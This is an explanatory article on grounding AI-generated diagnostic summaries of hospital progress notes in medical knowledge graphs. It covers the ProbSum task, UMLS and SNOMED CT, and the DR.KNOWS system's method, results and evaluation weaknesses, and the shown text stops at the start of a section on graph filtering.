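# Grounding AI Diagnostic Summaries of Clinical Notes in a Medical Knowledge Graph

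## Diagnoses in clinical notes and the contents of a medical knowledge graph

A diagnostic summary is a list of a patient's active diagnoses and problems that a language model writes from a clinical note. Hospital notes are long and repetitive, and doctors often skip parts of them, which can lead to missed or mistaken diagnoses. A reliable short list would therefore be useful, but language models also list unsupported diagnoses. One proposed remedy is to ground the summary in a medical knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are medical concepts and whose labelled links represent relations between them, such as a virus causing a disease. A program finds the note's concepts in the graph and uses the links to guide the model before it writes or to check the list afterwards.

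Researchers disagree about how to ground diagnostic summaries in a knowledge graph and how much it helps. Some put chains of links from the graph into the model's prompt. Others delete any diagnosis that the graph does not connect to the note, or build their graphs from published diagnostic criteria instead of a general medical vocabulary. Some doubt that a graph adds much to a capable model. The disagreement is largely about what clinical notes and general medical graphs contain, and their contents overlap less than one might expect.

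### The progress note and the ProbSum task

Doctors write a daily progress note on each hospital patient, in a format that medical schools teach under the acronym SOAP. The subjective part holds what the patient reports, including symptoms and medical history. The objective part holds what staff measure or observe, such as vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. In the assessment, the doctor summarizes the patient's condition, emphasizing that day's most active problems. The plan sets out the treatment for each problem in turn.

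*Overview of the Problem List Summarization (ProbSum) 2023 Shared Task* (Gao, Dligach and colleagues, 2023) gives a shortened example. A 72-year-old man with metastatic rectal cancer comes in with severe diarrhoea, which his doctors attribute to chemotherapy. He is now vomiting blood and bleeding from the rectum, his temperature has reached 38.1 °C, and an endoscopy has found ulceration from the oesophagus to the duodenum. His doctors' plan covers six problems: gastrointestinal bleeding, diarrhoea, the ulceration, acute renal failure, rectal cancer, and superior vena cava syndrome (an obstruction of the large vein that drains the upper body). All except acute renal failure are easy to find in the rest of the extract. A doctor would normally recognise acute renal failure from laboratory values, without needing to see it named.

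The task is to hide the plan, give a model the other three parts, and ask it for a list of problems. The problems named in the plan serve as the reference list. Gao and colleagues ran this task as an open competition called ProbSum in 2023, and the notes they prepared for it have become a common test set. The notes come from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from about 60,000 critical-care admissions at a Boston hospital. The training set has 768 notes with 2,783 diagnoses, or between three and four per note on average. A critical-care physician annotated another 237 notes, each from a different patient, for the test set. Researchers need credentialed access through PhysioNet, which hosts the data.

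The annotators marked the words in the plan that name a problem and separated them from the words about treatment. They kept only diagnoses that were active and relevant, judging from that note alone. The resulting reference list therefore shows what one medical team was treating on one day, which is close but not identical to the patient's true list of diagnoses.

The task is difficult because notes include old diagnoses that no longer matter and text added for billing. They also have tables of laboratory values in the middle of prose and many abbreviations, such as "BRBPR" for bright red blood per rectum in the example above.

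The largest difficulty is that many of the reference diagnoses do not appear in the input text. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, using the full set of 1,005 notes, while testing DR.KNOWS, a system that supplies graph paths to a language model. They used a program to extract medical concepts from the input and the reference diagnoses. An average note had about 16 concepts in the input and 3.5 in the reference list, and 48.92% of the reference concepts did not occur in the input. A system that only copies diagnoses from the note will therefore miss about half of them, which a model would have to infer.

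That 49% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of reasoning. If the program misses a phrase or treats two wordings of the same disease as different concepts, it counts the diagnosis as absent even though a reader would have found it. The share also depends heavily on where the reference list comes from. It was below 1% in a second dataset, 4,815 notes from the University of Wisconsin health system. A program had extracted those reference diagnoses from the text, so a system could score well largely by copying.

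### Three senses of "unsupported"

A model that must go beyond the text for half of its answers will sometimes go too far, in different ways. In an invented example, a woman of 70 arrives after three days of fever and cough. The doctor writes that she has hypertension and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and no history of diabetes. Her temperature is 38.7 °C, her pulse is 112, her chest X-ray is clear and her long-term blood sugar is normal. A nasal swab is positive for influenza A. Her creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, has risen from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL. The doctor's plan lists influenza, acute kidney injury, atrial fibrillation and hypertension.

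Suppose a model reads everything except the plan and returns five diagnoses: influenza, atrial fibrillation, type 2 diabetes, pulmonary embolism and bacterial bronchitis.

The patient's record contradicts the diabetes. The doctor wrote that she has no history of it, and the blood test agrees.

By contrast, the findings do not justify a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, although they do not exclude it. A clot can cause a cough and a fast pulse, but influenza with a fever accounts for both, and nothing else in the note suggests a clot.

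The bacterial bronchitis goes wrong in its medicine. Suppose the model gives as its reason that the swab found influenza A, "a bacterium". The model has read the swab result correctly, and the step from a bacterium in the airway to a bacterial infection is a natural one. The claim in the middle is false, because influenza A is a virus. (There is a bacterium with a confusingly similar name, *Haemophilus influenzae*.)

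The model has also left out the kidney injury and the hypertension, and checking the five listed diagnoses will not reveal these omissions.

A general medical graph is much more useful against some of these faults than others. It is best suited to the false claim about influenza, because a program can start at the node for influenza A virus, follow the "is a" links upwards, and reach "virus" without passing "bacterium".

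The graph can only partly test the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. A program can check whether the graph links pulmonary embolism to cough, and if it does, embolism is at least a sensible kind of diagnosis. But the link doesn't show how often a cough comes from a clot, or whether influenza better explains this woman's case.

The graph provides no evidence against the diabetes diagnosis. Its node for type 2 diabetes, with its synonyms and broader categories, is the same for every patient. Only this woman's record contains information about whether she has the disease. A program that matches words but ignores the "no" in "no history of diabetes" could make things worse by finding the concept in the note and counting the diagnosis as well supported.

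### What UMLS and SNOMED CT contain

Most of this research uses a graph from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine maintains. Donald Lindberg launched the project soon after he joined the library in 1984. *Something New and Different*, by Humphreys and Tuttle, describes two aims: to help computers understand biomedical meaning and to bring together information from separate sources, such as patient records and the medical literature. Both were difficult because each source had its own vocabulary. A billing system, a library index and a hospital record might use three different terms for one disease, and computers could not tell that the terms meant the same thing.

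UMLS deals with this in its main component, the Metathesaurus, which groups all the names for one meaning under a single concept. Each concept has a code called a concept unique identifier (CUI). The code for fever is C0015967, whatever word a doctor uses for it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), the May 2026 release holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million distinct names from 195 source vocabularies. That is roughly five names per concept, some in languages other than English.

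Research papers often quote other totals. Gao and colleagues, for example, describe a graph of 4.5 million concepts and 15 million relations. The totals differ partly because the library consolidated some sources in 2022 and retired the associated concepts the following year (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026, *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*). Two systems described as using "UMLS" may therefore use graphs of quite different sizes.

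Every concept also has at least one of about 130 semantic types, which are broad categories such as "Disease or Syndrome" or "Pharmacologic Substance". A program can use these types to keep the diseases among a note's concepts and drop the drugs, body parts and dates.

The relations between concepts are classified at two levels of detail. The source vocabularies supply their own specific labels, such as "has_finding_site", which connects a disease to the part of the body it affects. Zeng and colleagues counted 1,037 of these labels in the second release of 2025. The library also sorts every relation into one of 13 broad categories, the vaguest of which indicate little more than that two concepts are related.

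SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals use in their electronic records, is the most important source vocabulary for clinical notes. Chang and Sung (2024), in *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models*, call it the most comprehensive vocabulary in UMLS. It consists of concepts, their human-readable descriptions, and two kinds of relationships. The "is a" relationships form a hierarchy, in which viral pneumonia is a pneumonia and pneumonia is a lung disease. The attribute relationships run across the hierarchy and specify properties such as the site or cause of a disease. The September 2025 US edition has 382,170 active concepts and 1,336,381 active relationships, or about 3.5 relationships per concept, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025).

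Many research systems, including DR.KNOWS, use only SNOMED CT. This keeps the graph to a manageable size and close to the language clinicians use. However, Zeng and colleagues note that drug names and dosages, for instance, require other vocabularies such as RxNorm, so a system without those vocabularies cannot follow a chain of relations that passes through them.

The UMLS was not designed for diagnosis. The National Library of Medicine's *About the UMLS* describes its resources as multi-purpose and "not optimized for particular applications". According to the library's *UMLS Reference Manual* (2009), when two source vocabularies give conflicting relations between the same concepts, the library keeps both. It also keeps names and relations that "lack face validity", because different views may suit different tasks. The manual warns that developers must customise the Metathesaurus for almost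 any specific use, and that a vocabulary essential for one purpose can be harmful for another. For example, LOINC, a standard for exchanging laboratory data, may harm the performance of programs that process ordinary text.

A link in UMLS means that at least one source vocabulary contains that relation, for whatever purpose its makers had. Nobody built the links so that a chain of them from a symptom to a disease would measure how strongly the symptom indicates the disease.

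### From the words of a note to a candidate diagnosis

To use the graph, a program must first match phrases in the note to concept identifiers, a step called concept linking. A good linker assigns the same identifier to "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Abbreviations are harder. "MI" can stand for myocardial infarction or for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, and the linker has to use the context to choose between them. Linkers make many mistakes, and missed or confused concepts cause errors in every later step.

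Once the program has its starting concepts, it moves through the graph in hops. A hop is a single step along a relation, and a chain of hops is a knowledge path. Gao and colleagues give the example of a woman with a fever, a cough and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). The program links those words to their concepts and collects every concept one hop away. Most of these neighbours are of no use, so it scores them by how well they fit the description of the patient and keeps only the best few. It then takes a second hop from those, which leads to two candidate diagnoses, "Pneumonia and influenza" and "Respiratory distress syndrome".

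Both are sensible suggestions for this patient, mostly because of the scoring between the hops. A path alone is weak evidence for a diagnosis. In SNOMED CT, pneumonia and lung cancer are two hops apart because both have the lung as their site, but no doctor would diagnose cancer from that connection.

The number of paths also grows very quickly with each hop. Zeng and colleagues linked the concepts in PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, to the full UMLS and counted how many other concepts were within reach. There were thousands within two hops and more than a million, over a quarter of UMLS, within five. Most systems stop at two hops, a limit that Zeng and colleagues trace to earlier work on graphs of everyday knowledge, which are far sparser than UMLS, rather than to any finding about medicine.

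The last step is to give the selected paths to the model. Usually the program writes them out as text and adds them to the prompt, which is called retrieval. For the invented patient with influenza, the prompt might contain the note, a line such as "Influenza has causative agent influenza virus", and a request for a list of diagnoses. Other systems feed the graph to the model through a separate neural network, or train the model on it beforehand. With retrieval, the model may not follow the paths it is given.

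### Precision, recall and F-score

Researchers judge the resulting lists mainly by comparing them with the reference list. Precision is the share of the proposed diagnoses that are on the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference list that the model proposed. For the invented patient, the model returned five diagnoses, two of which (influenza and atrial fibrillation) were among the doctor's four, so its precision is 2/5, or 40%, and its recall is 2/4, or 50%.

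It is easy to raise either number at the expense of the other. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging A Medical Knowledge Graph into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, an early version of the DR.KNOWS paper, scored a program that simply returned every medical concept it found in a ProbSum note. Its recall was 57% and its precision 14%. The usual way to combine the two is the F-score, their harmonic mean:

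F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the invented patient, this gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A list with perfect recall and 10% precision has an F-score of 18%, while the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. The ProbSum competition used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's list and the reference list. The best of the eight teams, from the University of Cambridge, reached an F-score of 32.77 out of 100, against 18.80 for the organisers' baseline, with language models much smaller than today's. ROUGE-L ignores meaning, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, so "heart attack" scores zero when the reference is "myocardial infarction". Comparing concept identifiers instead of words solves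 the synonym problem but adds the linker's mistakes.

Neither method distinguishes between kinds of unsupported diagnosis. For the woman with influenza, predicting diabetes, which her record contradicts, lowers the model's precision exactly as much as predicting embolism, which was merely unlikely. A correct diagnosis that her doctor left out of the plan would lower it just as much.

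## Giving the model graph paths before it names diagnoses

A language model has to supply about half of the ProbSum diagnoses from medical knowledge it learned in training, and a doctor reading the list cannot see where an item came from. Graph paths could help with both problems. They show the model candidate diagnoses it might otherwise miss, and each candidate comes with a chain of relations that a doctor can follow back to the note. Filtering a finished list through the graph can remove diagnoses but cannot add missing ones. Adding paths to the prompt also gives the model new medical knowledge without retraining.

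DR.KNOWS, short for Diagnostic Reasoning Knowledge Graph System, applies this idea to progress notes. Gao and colleagues posted a first version in August 2023 and a revised one, published in *JMIR AI*, in February 2025. They modelled the system on an account of diagnosis in which a doctor examines the patient's data, recalls relevant medical knowledge, and then forms and tests hypotheses. A neural network handles the recall by searching the graph for paths relevant to the patient. A separate language model then uses the note and the paths to produce a list of diagnoses.

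### Collecting the neighbours

Two existing programs, cTAKES and QuickUMLS, do the concept linking. They mark everything they recognise, including words such as "female" and "recent" that give little information about any disease.

Gao and colleagues cut down the SNOMED CT graph by hand before any search. A board-certified physician on the team judged 107 of the 270 kinds of relation they started with relevant to diagnosis, and they kept only those. The physician kept "causative agent of", for example, and dropped "inverse isa", which leads from a broad category to its members. With fewer relations, the program has fewer neighbours to score and fewer links unrelated to disease.

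For each concept in the note, the program fetches every concept one hop away, along with the relations between them. *Large Language Models and Medical Knowledge Grounding for Diagnosis Prediction*, a preprint on the same system by Gao, Li and colleagues (latest version June 2024), reports that a UMLS concept has from 2 to about 33,000 concepts within one hop, with a median of 368. If a note had 16 concepts and every concept had the median number of neighbours, there would be about 5,900 one-hop paths and more than two million two-hop paths. DR.KNOWS avoids most of this work by scoring between hops.

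### Representing concepts as vectors

To score a path, the program needs a numerical description of everything on it. It first joins all the names that UMLS lists for a concept and runs them through SapBERT, a language model trained to give similar numerical representations to different names for the same medical concept. The output is a vector, h, a long list of numbers representing the concept's meaning.

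That vector reflects the concept's names but not its place in the graph. A graph neural network adds this information by mixing in the vectors of the concept's neighbours, one layer at a time:

new h = MLP((1 + ε) × h + Σ ReLU(h_s, e_s))

The sum runs over the concept's neighbours, where h_s is the vector for neighbour s and e_s represents the relation that joins s to the concept. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and MLP is a small neural network. The number ε, learned in training, controls how much weight the concept's own vector gets relative to its neighbours. After one layer, the vector for pneumonia contains some information about its neighbours, and after two layers it also contains some about their neighbours. The program then joins the outputs of all the layers end to end. Gao and colleagues chose this design, a graph isomorphism network, because it is especially good at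 distinguishing concepts whose surroundings differ.

Some concepts are still poor places to start. The neighbours of "recent", for instance, are mostly of no use for finding a disease. The program therefore multiplies each concept's vector by a weight:

W = TF-IDF(concept) × Σ TF-IDF(semantic types of the concept)

TF-IDF is an old measure from document search. It gives a high weight to an item that occurs often in one document and rarely in the others, so a word that appears in nearly every note gets a low weight.

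### Scoring the paths

Each path also has a vector, p. It begins as the vector of the starting concept, and at every hop a small network, FFN, adds the next relation and the concept at its far end:

new p = FFN(W₁ × p + W₂ × (e ; t))

Here e is the vector for the relation, t is the vector for the concept it leads to, and the semicolon joins them end to end. W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights.

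The program next has to judge how well the path suits this particular patient. It compares p with two more vectors from SapBERT: x, for the text of the note, and v, for the list of concepts found in it. Gao and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One, which uses a standard component called multi-head attention, lays out the comparison explicitly:

H = (x ; p ; x − p ; x ⊙ p)

Z = (v ; p ; v − p ; v ⊙ p)

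α = MultiAttn(H ⊙ Z)

S = φ(ReLU(σ(α)))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The layout comes from research on natural language inference, where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Similarly, a candidate concept can add to the patient's description, add nothing or conflict with it, and the difference and product can help the network distinguish these cases. The last line converts the result into a score, S.

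The alternative, trilinear attention, leaves the network to find the pattern by itself:

α = Σ x_a · v_b · p_c · W_abc

Each term in the sum multiplies one number from x, one from v and one from p by a learned weight specific to that combination. If each vector had two numbers, there would be eight combinations. The program computes S from α as before.

Several paths can lead to the same concept. In the earlier example, the woman's fever, cough and sepsis might all link to one disease. The program adds up the scores of all the paths that reach a concept, converts the totals into shares that sum to one, and keeps the N concepts with the largest shares. N ranged from four to eight in the experiments. The second hop starts from these concepts, and the program scores the new paths in the same way.

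If the program finds no suitable diagnosis further on, it ends the path with a "self-loop", a link from a concept to itself. A diagnosis already in the note also gets a self-loop. For example, if the note mentions ileus (a bowel that has stopped moving its contents), the path is "ileus, self, ileus".

### Training the scorer

The network learns from notes whose diagnoses are known. In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues divided the ProbSum training set into groups of 600, 81 and 87 notes, for training, tuning and testing. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here has two parts:

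L = L_pred + L_CL

The prediction loss, L_pred, is ordinary binary cross-entropy:

L_pred = −Σ (y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q))

For each selected concept, y is 1 if the concept is on the reference list and 0 if not, and q is the probability that the network gives it. A correct diagnosis adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

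The contrastive loss, L_CL, deals with whole paths:

L_CL = Σ max(cos(A, f−) − cos(A, f+) + margin, 0)

A is the product x ⊙ v, which stands for the patient. The vector f+ belongs to a path that ends at a correct diagnosis, and f− to a path that starts from the same note and ends at a wrong one. The cosine measures how similar two vectors are. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the correct path has a similarity of 0.7 to the patient and the wrong path has 0.6. The loss is then 0.1, and it falls to zero once the wrong path drops to 0.5. (The 2023 version prints the two cosines the other way round, which would reward the wrong paths if cos means similarity, but its explanation in words matches the formula here.)

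### The prompt

After the search, the program writes the best paths into the prompt as text. Gao and colleagues compared two styles, a plain clause and a chain with arrows, such as "Infectious Diseases → has pathological process → Pneumonia", and the arrows worked better in preliminary tests. A computer scientist wrote three candidate prompts and medical experts wrote two more. The team had ChatGPT paraphrase them and kept the wording with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The final prompt tells the model to imagine it is a medical professional with a knowledge graph. It asks for the top three direct and indirect diagnoses, lists the paths after the note, and requests an explanation. For fewer than 20 test notes, the search found no paths and the model got only the note.

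Gao and colleagues gave every model only the subjective and assessment parts of the note, because one of the tested models, T5, could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They left out the objective part, which mainly holds numbers. This matters for diagnoses that depend on laboratory values, such as acute renal failure. If the assessment did not mention the kidneys, neither the graph search nor the language model had evidence for that diagnosis.

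### How well the search finds diagnoses

Gao and colleagues first tested the search without a language model. DR.KNOWS had to find the identifiers of the diagnoses in the plan, and they compared it with QuickUMLS, which returned every concept it found. On ProbSum notes, the best version of DR.KNOWS used the trilinear scorer and returned six concepts. Its F-score was 25.20, against 21.13 for QuickUMLS. Its precision was also higher, at 19.10% against 13.59%, but its recall was much lower, at 37.06% against 56.91%.

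Three features of this test make the result look better than it is. First, the team removed any reference diagnosis that lay more than two hops from every concept in the note. DR.KNOWS searches only two hops, so it could not have found these diagnoses. The 37% is therefore a share of the reachable diagnoses, and the share of the doctor's whole list would be lower. The restriction helps QuickUMLS in the same way, so it doesn't distort the comparison between the two, but it would distort a comparison with a language model, which can name a disease whether or not the graph has a link to it.

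The baseline is also weak. The reference list contained only concepts of the semantic type "Disease or Syndrome", but QuickUMLS returned concepts of every type, including procedures, dates and body parts. Deleting everything except diseases from its output would have cost it no correct answers and would have raised its precision, perhaps by a lot. With about 16 concepts in an average note and a lead of only four points in the F-score, such a filter might have closed the gap. (A strict filter on that type probably also removed cancers from the reference list, since UMLS files them under "Neoplastic Process".)

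The third problem is that the F-score of 25.20 may have been calculated differently from the others in the results table. It is almost exactly what the F-score formula gives from the printed precision and recall. Every other printed F-score is lower than the formula's result, which is normal if the team calculated an F-score for each note and then averaged them. If the 25.20 did come from a different calculation, the fair comparison is with the 21.9 that the formula gives for QuickUMLS, and the lead is closer to three points than four.

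The other settings scored lower. The trilinear scorer got 20.93 when it returned four concepts, and the multi-head scorer got 23.10 with four concepts and 19.94 with six. Two of the four published settings therefore beat QuickUMLS on ProbSum, and two fell slightly short of it. It is also unclear whether weighting the concepts helps. In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues also ran the scorers without the weights. With four concepts returned, the two scorers got 24.77 and 24.63, both higher than either got with weights at that setting.

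On the Wisconsin notes, where nearly all reference diagnoses also appear in the input, the trilinear scorer reached an F-score of 25.70 with eight concepts, compared with 20.09 for QuickUMLS, but its recall was 45%, half that of QuickUMLS.

My reading of these numbers would be too harsh if it stopped here, though.

The search only has to produce suggestions for a language model, not a finished list of diagnoses, so a few wrong suggestions do little harm if the model can recognise and discard them.

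### Language models with and without the paths

Gao and colleagues tested this with two models. They fine-tuned three variants of T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on ProbSum notes. They could not fine-tune ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), so they gave it instructions alone ("zero-shot") or instructions with three or five worked examples ("3-shot" and "5-shot"). The scores below are for the 237 notes in the ProbSum test set. The concept F-score is the one based on identifiers.

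| Model | ROUGE-L without paths | ROUGE-L with paths | Concept F-score without paths | Concept F-score with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 29.08 | 30.72 | 26.19 | 27.78 |
| Flan-T5 (trained to follow instructions) | 27.02 | 30.00 | 25.32 | 27.38 |
| Clinical-T5 (trained on hospital notes) | 25.84 | 25.97 | 19.61 | 23.17 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 19.77 | 15.49 | 16.04 | 18.21 |
| ChatGPT, 3-shot | 21.84 | 24.32 | 21.02 | 25.30 |
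| ChatGPT, 5-shot | 21.23 | 25.43 | 20.96 | 26.02 |

The concept F-score rose in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. This consistency is the best evidence for the method. With five examples, the paths raised both ChatGPT's precision, from 19.67% to 24.56%, and its recall, from 22.45% to 27.76%. The best ROUGE-L score, 30.72, would have placed third in the 2023 ProbSum competition, where the top two teams combined several models.

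In the zero-shot case, ROUGE-L fell while the concept F-score rose, probably because of how DR.KNOWS names concepts. It writes each concept in a path using the first name that UMLS lists. Where a doctor writes "HTN" for high blood pressure, the path has "systemic arterial hypertension", and ChatGPT copied the longer name, which lowers ROUGE-L but not the concept F-score. ROUGE-L went up once the prompt included worked examples, which probably taught ChatGPT the doctors' style.

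Some of the gain in the concept score may also come from ChatGPT using more standard wording for the same diagnoses. The scoring program compares UMLS identifiers, which it can find more easily when the answer uses official UMLS names. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the word-matching score also improved in the 3-shot and 5-shot settings.

The size of the gains is also uncertain for other reasons. Gao and colleagues report the best score across all prompt styles, and in the 2023 version T5 had more styles to choose from with paths than without, so the path version had more chances to do well by luck. The confidence intervals look unreliable too. The 3-shot ROUGE-L score with paths, 24.32, lies outside its own interval of 22.44 to 24.25, and the 5-shot score has the same problem. Many of the intervals are only about one point wide. Recall on a note with four reference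 diagnoses can be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so an average over 237 such notes should be uncertain by about three points in either direction. With that much noise, a gain of five points is probably real, but a gain of 1.6 points may not be.

Even with the paths, about three quarters of the concepts the models proposed were not on the reference list. Some of these were surely correct diagnoses that the doctor had left out of the plan or that the linker had mismatched. Still, a doctor would have to check every item before using such a list. Plain T5, a small model fine-tuned on several hundred notes without any graph, scored 26.19 on this test, slightly above ChatGPT with five examples and the paths.

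### What the clinical reviewers found

Because automatic scores do not measure the quality of reasoning, Gao and colleagues asked two medical professionals to read the explanations ChatGPT gave for 92 of the test notes, with and without paths, in the 5-shot setting. Two senior physicians trained them on sample cases until their agreement reached a κ of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This evaluation excluded the T5 models because they did not produce explanations when asked.

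The "rationale" item concerns incorrect steps in the reasoning. Reviewers strongly agreed with ChatGPT's reasoning for 51 of the 92 notes (55%) when it had the paths and for 46 (50%) when it did not, with a reported P value below .001. This small improvement of five notes cannot produce so low a P value in a paired test, so the test must have used the whole five-point scale. Because it treated the points as unordered categories, it shows that the distribution of ratings changed, but not by itself that the ratings improved.

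The reviewers answered "yes" to the omission question for 15 notes with paths (16%) and 9 without (10%), a difference that could easily be chance (P=.16). Gao and colleagues label this result "omission of diagnoses", but they define it as cases where the explanation gave no evidence for a diagnostic choice. The result is therefore poor evidence about how many of the patient's diagnoses the summary left out.

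The results on abstraction, which means going beyond what the note literally contains, are harder to interpret. Reviewers found abstraction in 88% of the explanations without paths and 78% of those with them (P=.03). Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the paths already containing the more abstract concepts, which leaves the model less to infer. Explanations with paths did better on a second item, "effective abstraction", which assessed whether the abstraction helped the reasoning (P=.002). But that item applies only to explanations that contain some abstraction, so the two conditions are not compared on quite the same notes.

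The item most relevant to unsupported diagnoses is "recall of knowledge", which was meant to catch both invented medical facts and true but irrelevant ones. Gao and colleagues show its result only in a chart of all the reasoning items and give no number for it in the text. In their discussion, they describe the system only as "potentially reducing factual errors". A clear fall in invented facts would have been the most direct support for their approach, so I would expect them to have mentioned it.

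The published evaluation covers only the explanations. The 2024 preprint also includes ratings of the diagnoses, which are less encouraging. Gao and colleagues combined the reviewers' answers into scores from 0 to 1, and the median diagnosis score was about 0.66 with and without the paths. They found no overall difference in performance (P=.63), and the diagnoses were similar in plausibility, specificity, and omissions. They also found that ChatGPT omitted nothing in only about 15% of cases.

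The reviewers also judged 13% of the diagnoses to be abstractive (not named in the note) with the paths and 18% without them (P=.09). The main argument for supplying paths is that they help a model reach such diagnoses, but the reviewers saw no sign of an increase. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer than half of the reference diagnoses are abstractive, which leaves the graph less room to help.

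The automatic F-scores rose by up to five points, but reviewers who read the lists saw no difference in the diagnoses. With 92 notes, the reviewers could have missed a modest improvement, and their ratings combine several qualities, some of which the graph wouldn't affect. Their ratings of the diagnoses still deserve more weight than the F-scores, because a doctor would also use the list by reading it.

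### Where the paths went wrong

One worked case from the 2023 version includes both a success and several errors. A 68-year-old man had fallen while drunk and fractured his skull, with bleeding around the brain. In hospital he developed an ileus, worsening renal failure and stupor. The annotators listed his diagnoses as ileus, pneumonia, sepsis with acute tubular necrosis (a sudden form of kidney damage), uraemia and the bleeding around the brain.

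Without paths, ChatGPT listed the skull fracture with the bleeding, the ileus and the worsening renal failure. DR.KNOWS then supplied six paths, one of which ran from "blood" to "sepsis". With these paths, ChatGPT added sepsis, which the note did not name, and explained that the staff had taken blood cultures. The method is meant to help models find such unstated diagnoses, and no other model in the comparison found sepsis. However, the link from blood to sepsis is the same for every patient whose note mentions blood, so the path was more a reminder to consider sepsis than evidence that this patient had it.

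The same answer dropped the head injury on the grounds that the note did not describe its current state. It also added "unspecified chronic renal failure", from a graph path that led from renal failure to that concept. The annotators had recorded an acute problem, and the part of the note that Gao and colleagues print mentions only "worsening renal failure". But ChatGPT's explanation was that the chronic diagnosis came directly from the note. A doctor who trusted that explanation would mistake the graph's suggestion for a fact about the patient.

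Another patient had pneumonia, hypertension and respiratory distress. DR.KNOWS found a path from the concept of acuteness to stress ulcer, and this path caused the language models to list stress ulcer as a diagnosis without support.

The program also mishandled negation. One note stated that the patient had no known drug allergies, but the program started from the concept "drug allergy" and followed a link to "allergy to dimetindene", an antihistamine. Gao and colleagues do not report that ChatGPT repeated this error, but they warn that such a path could lead ChatGPT to invent an allergy. The path also runs from a broad category to one of its members, a kind of step that the physician's selection of relations might have been expected to prevent. For the same patient, the program followed "consulting with" to "consultation-action", which is harmless but adds nothing useful.

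In other cases the search found little useful information. For one patient, most of the paths repeated concepts from the note, and the rest led to a scrotal hernia and chronic neutrophilia (a lasting excess of one type of white blood cell), neither of which was relevant. One of the repeated concepts, a very rare inherited immune disorder called reticular dysgenesis, was probably a linking error.

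Correct paths did not always help either. The patient with no known drug allergies had cirrhosis of the liver, and DR.KNOWS supplied a path to it, but ChatGPT left it off the list. In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT mentioned the paths or the graph in its explanations for 78 of the 237 test notes, about a third. It may have used paths for other notes without mentioning them. Gao and colleagues suggest training an open model to use paths, because they could not inspect or adjust ChatGPT.

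Gao and colleagues trace the irrelevant paths mainly to poor starting concepts and to a ranking that depends on similarity of meaning. A concept can be close in meaning to the words of a note without being a likely explanation of the patient's illness. They propose adding probabilities so the program could account for how often a finding comes from a disease. SNOMED CT does not contain these frequencies, so they would have to come from patient records or another source.

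### Newer models and later work

All of these results come from T5, which dates from 2020, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. Current models are far more capable, so graph paths could help them less or more. A newer model probably needs fewer reminders, because it can already connect blood cultures with sepsis. But it may also be better at using a good path and ignoring a bad one, and it can read the whole note, including the laboratory values that T5 had no room for.

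Nobody appears to have published a rerun of DR.KNOWS with a current model. Later research addresses parts of the problem, such as *LogosKG* (2026), which cites DR.KNOWS and concerns faster retrieval from large knowledge graphs. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest later test of the general idea in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*. They used a different graph, PrimeKG, to guide step-by-step reasoning about hospital visits in MIMIC-III, and fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, on 400 or 1,000 visits.

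The models had to predict ten diseases and reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, better than classical prediction methods. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On a second set of patients, with no further training, accuracy rose from 0.40–0.51 to 0.72–0.77. These results are encouraging for small models, but beating classical methods does not show how much of the gain came from the graph and how much from fine-tuning. The task is also easier to score than a diagnostic summary, because the model chooses among ten diseases and cannot add an unsupported one from outside the list.

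## Removing diagnoses that the graph cannot connect to the note

In the DR.KNOWS tests, ChatGPT sometimes ignored or misread the graph paths in its prompt. Graph filtering uses the graph only after the model has written its list of diagnoses from the note. A separate program then looks up each diagnosis in the graph and deletes those with no connection to the note's concepts.

The advantages of filtering are mostly practical. The model cannot restore a diagnosis that the filter deletes. A hospital can apply the filter to any model's output, including that of a commercial model it cannot retrain. As with DR.KNOWS, a doctor can inspect the graph path behind each diagnosis. The filter's task is also simpler than that of DR.KNOWS, because it only has to decide whether to keep each diagnosis on the list.

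The filter depends on a missing path being good evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. A path can be missing because the graph is incomplete, because the linker did not recognise a phrase, or because the doctor inferred the disease from laboratory values that the linker cannot interpret. The filter also keeps any unsupported diagnosis that has a path, which could include both the embolism and the diabetes of the invented patient with influenza.

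### Searching the graph by matrix multiplication

*LogosKG*, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues from the laboratory that produced DR.KNOWS, contains the fullest test of graph filtering on progress notes. Much of the paper concerns speed, because a filter has to find everything within a few hops of the note's concepts, and ordinary search programs slow down badly as the number of hops increases.

Their program treats the graph as a list of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Here is an invented graph with five concepts and four triples:

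| Triple | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fever | symptom of | influenza |
| 2 | fever | symptom of | pneumonia |
| 3 | pneumonia | has site | lung |
| 4 | lung | site of | lung cancer |

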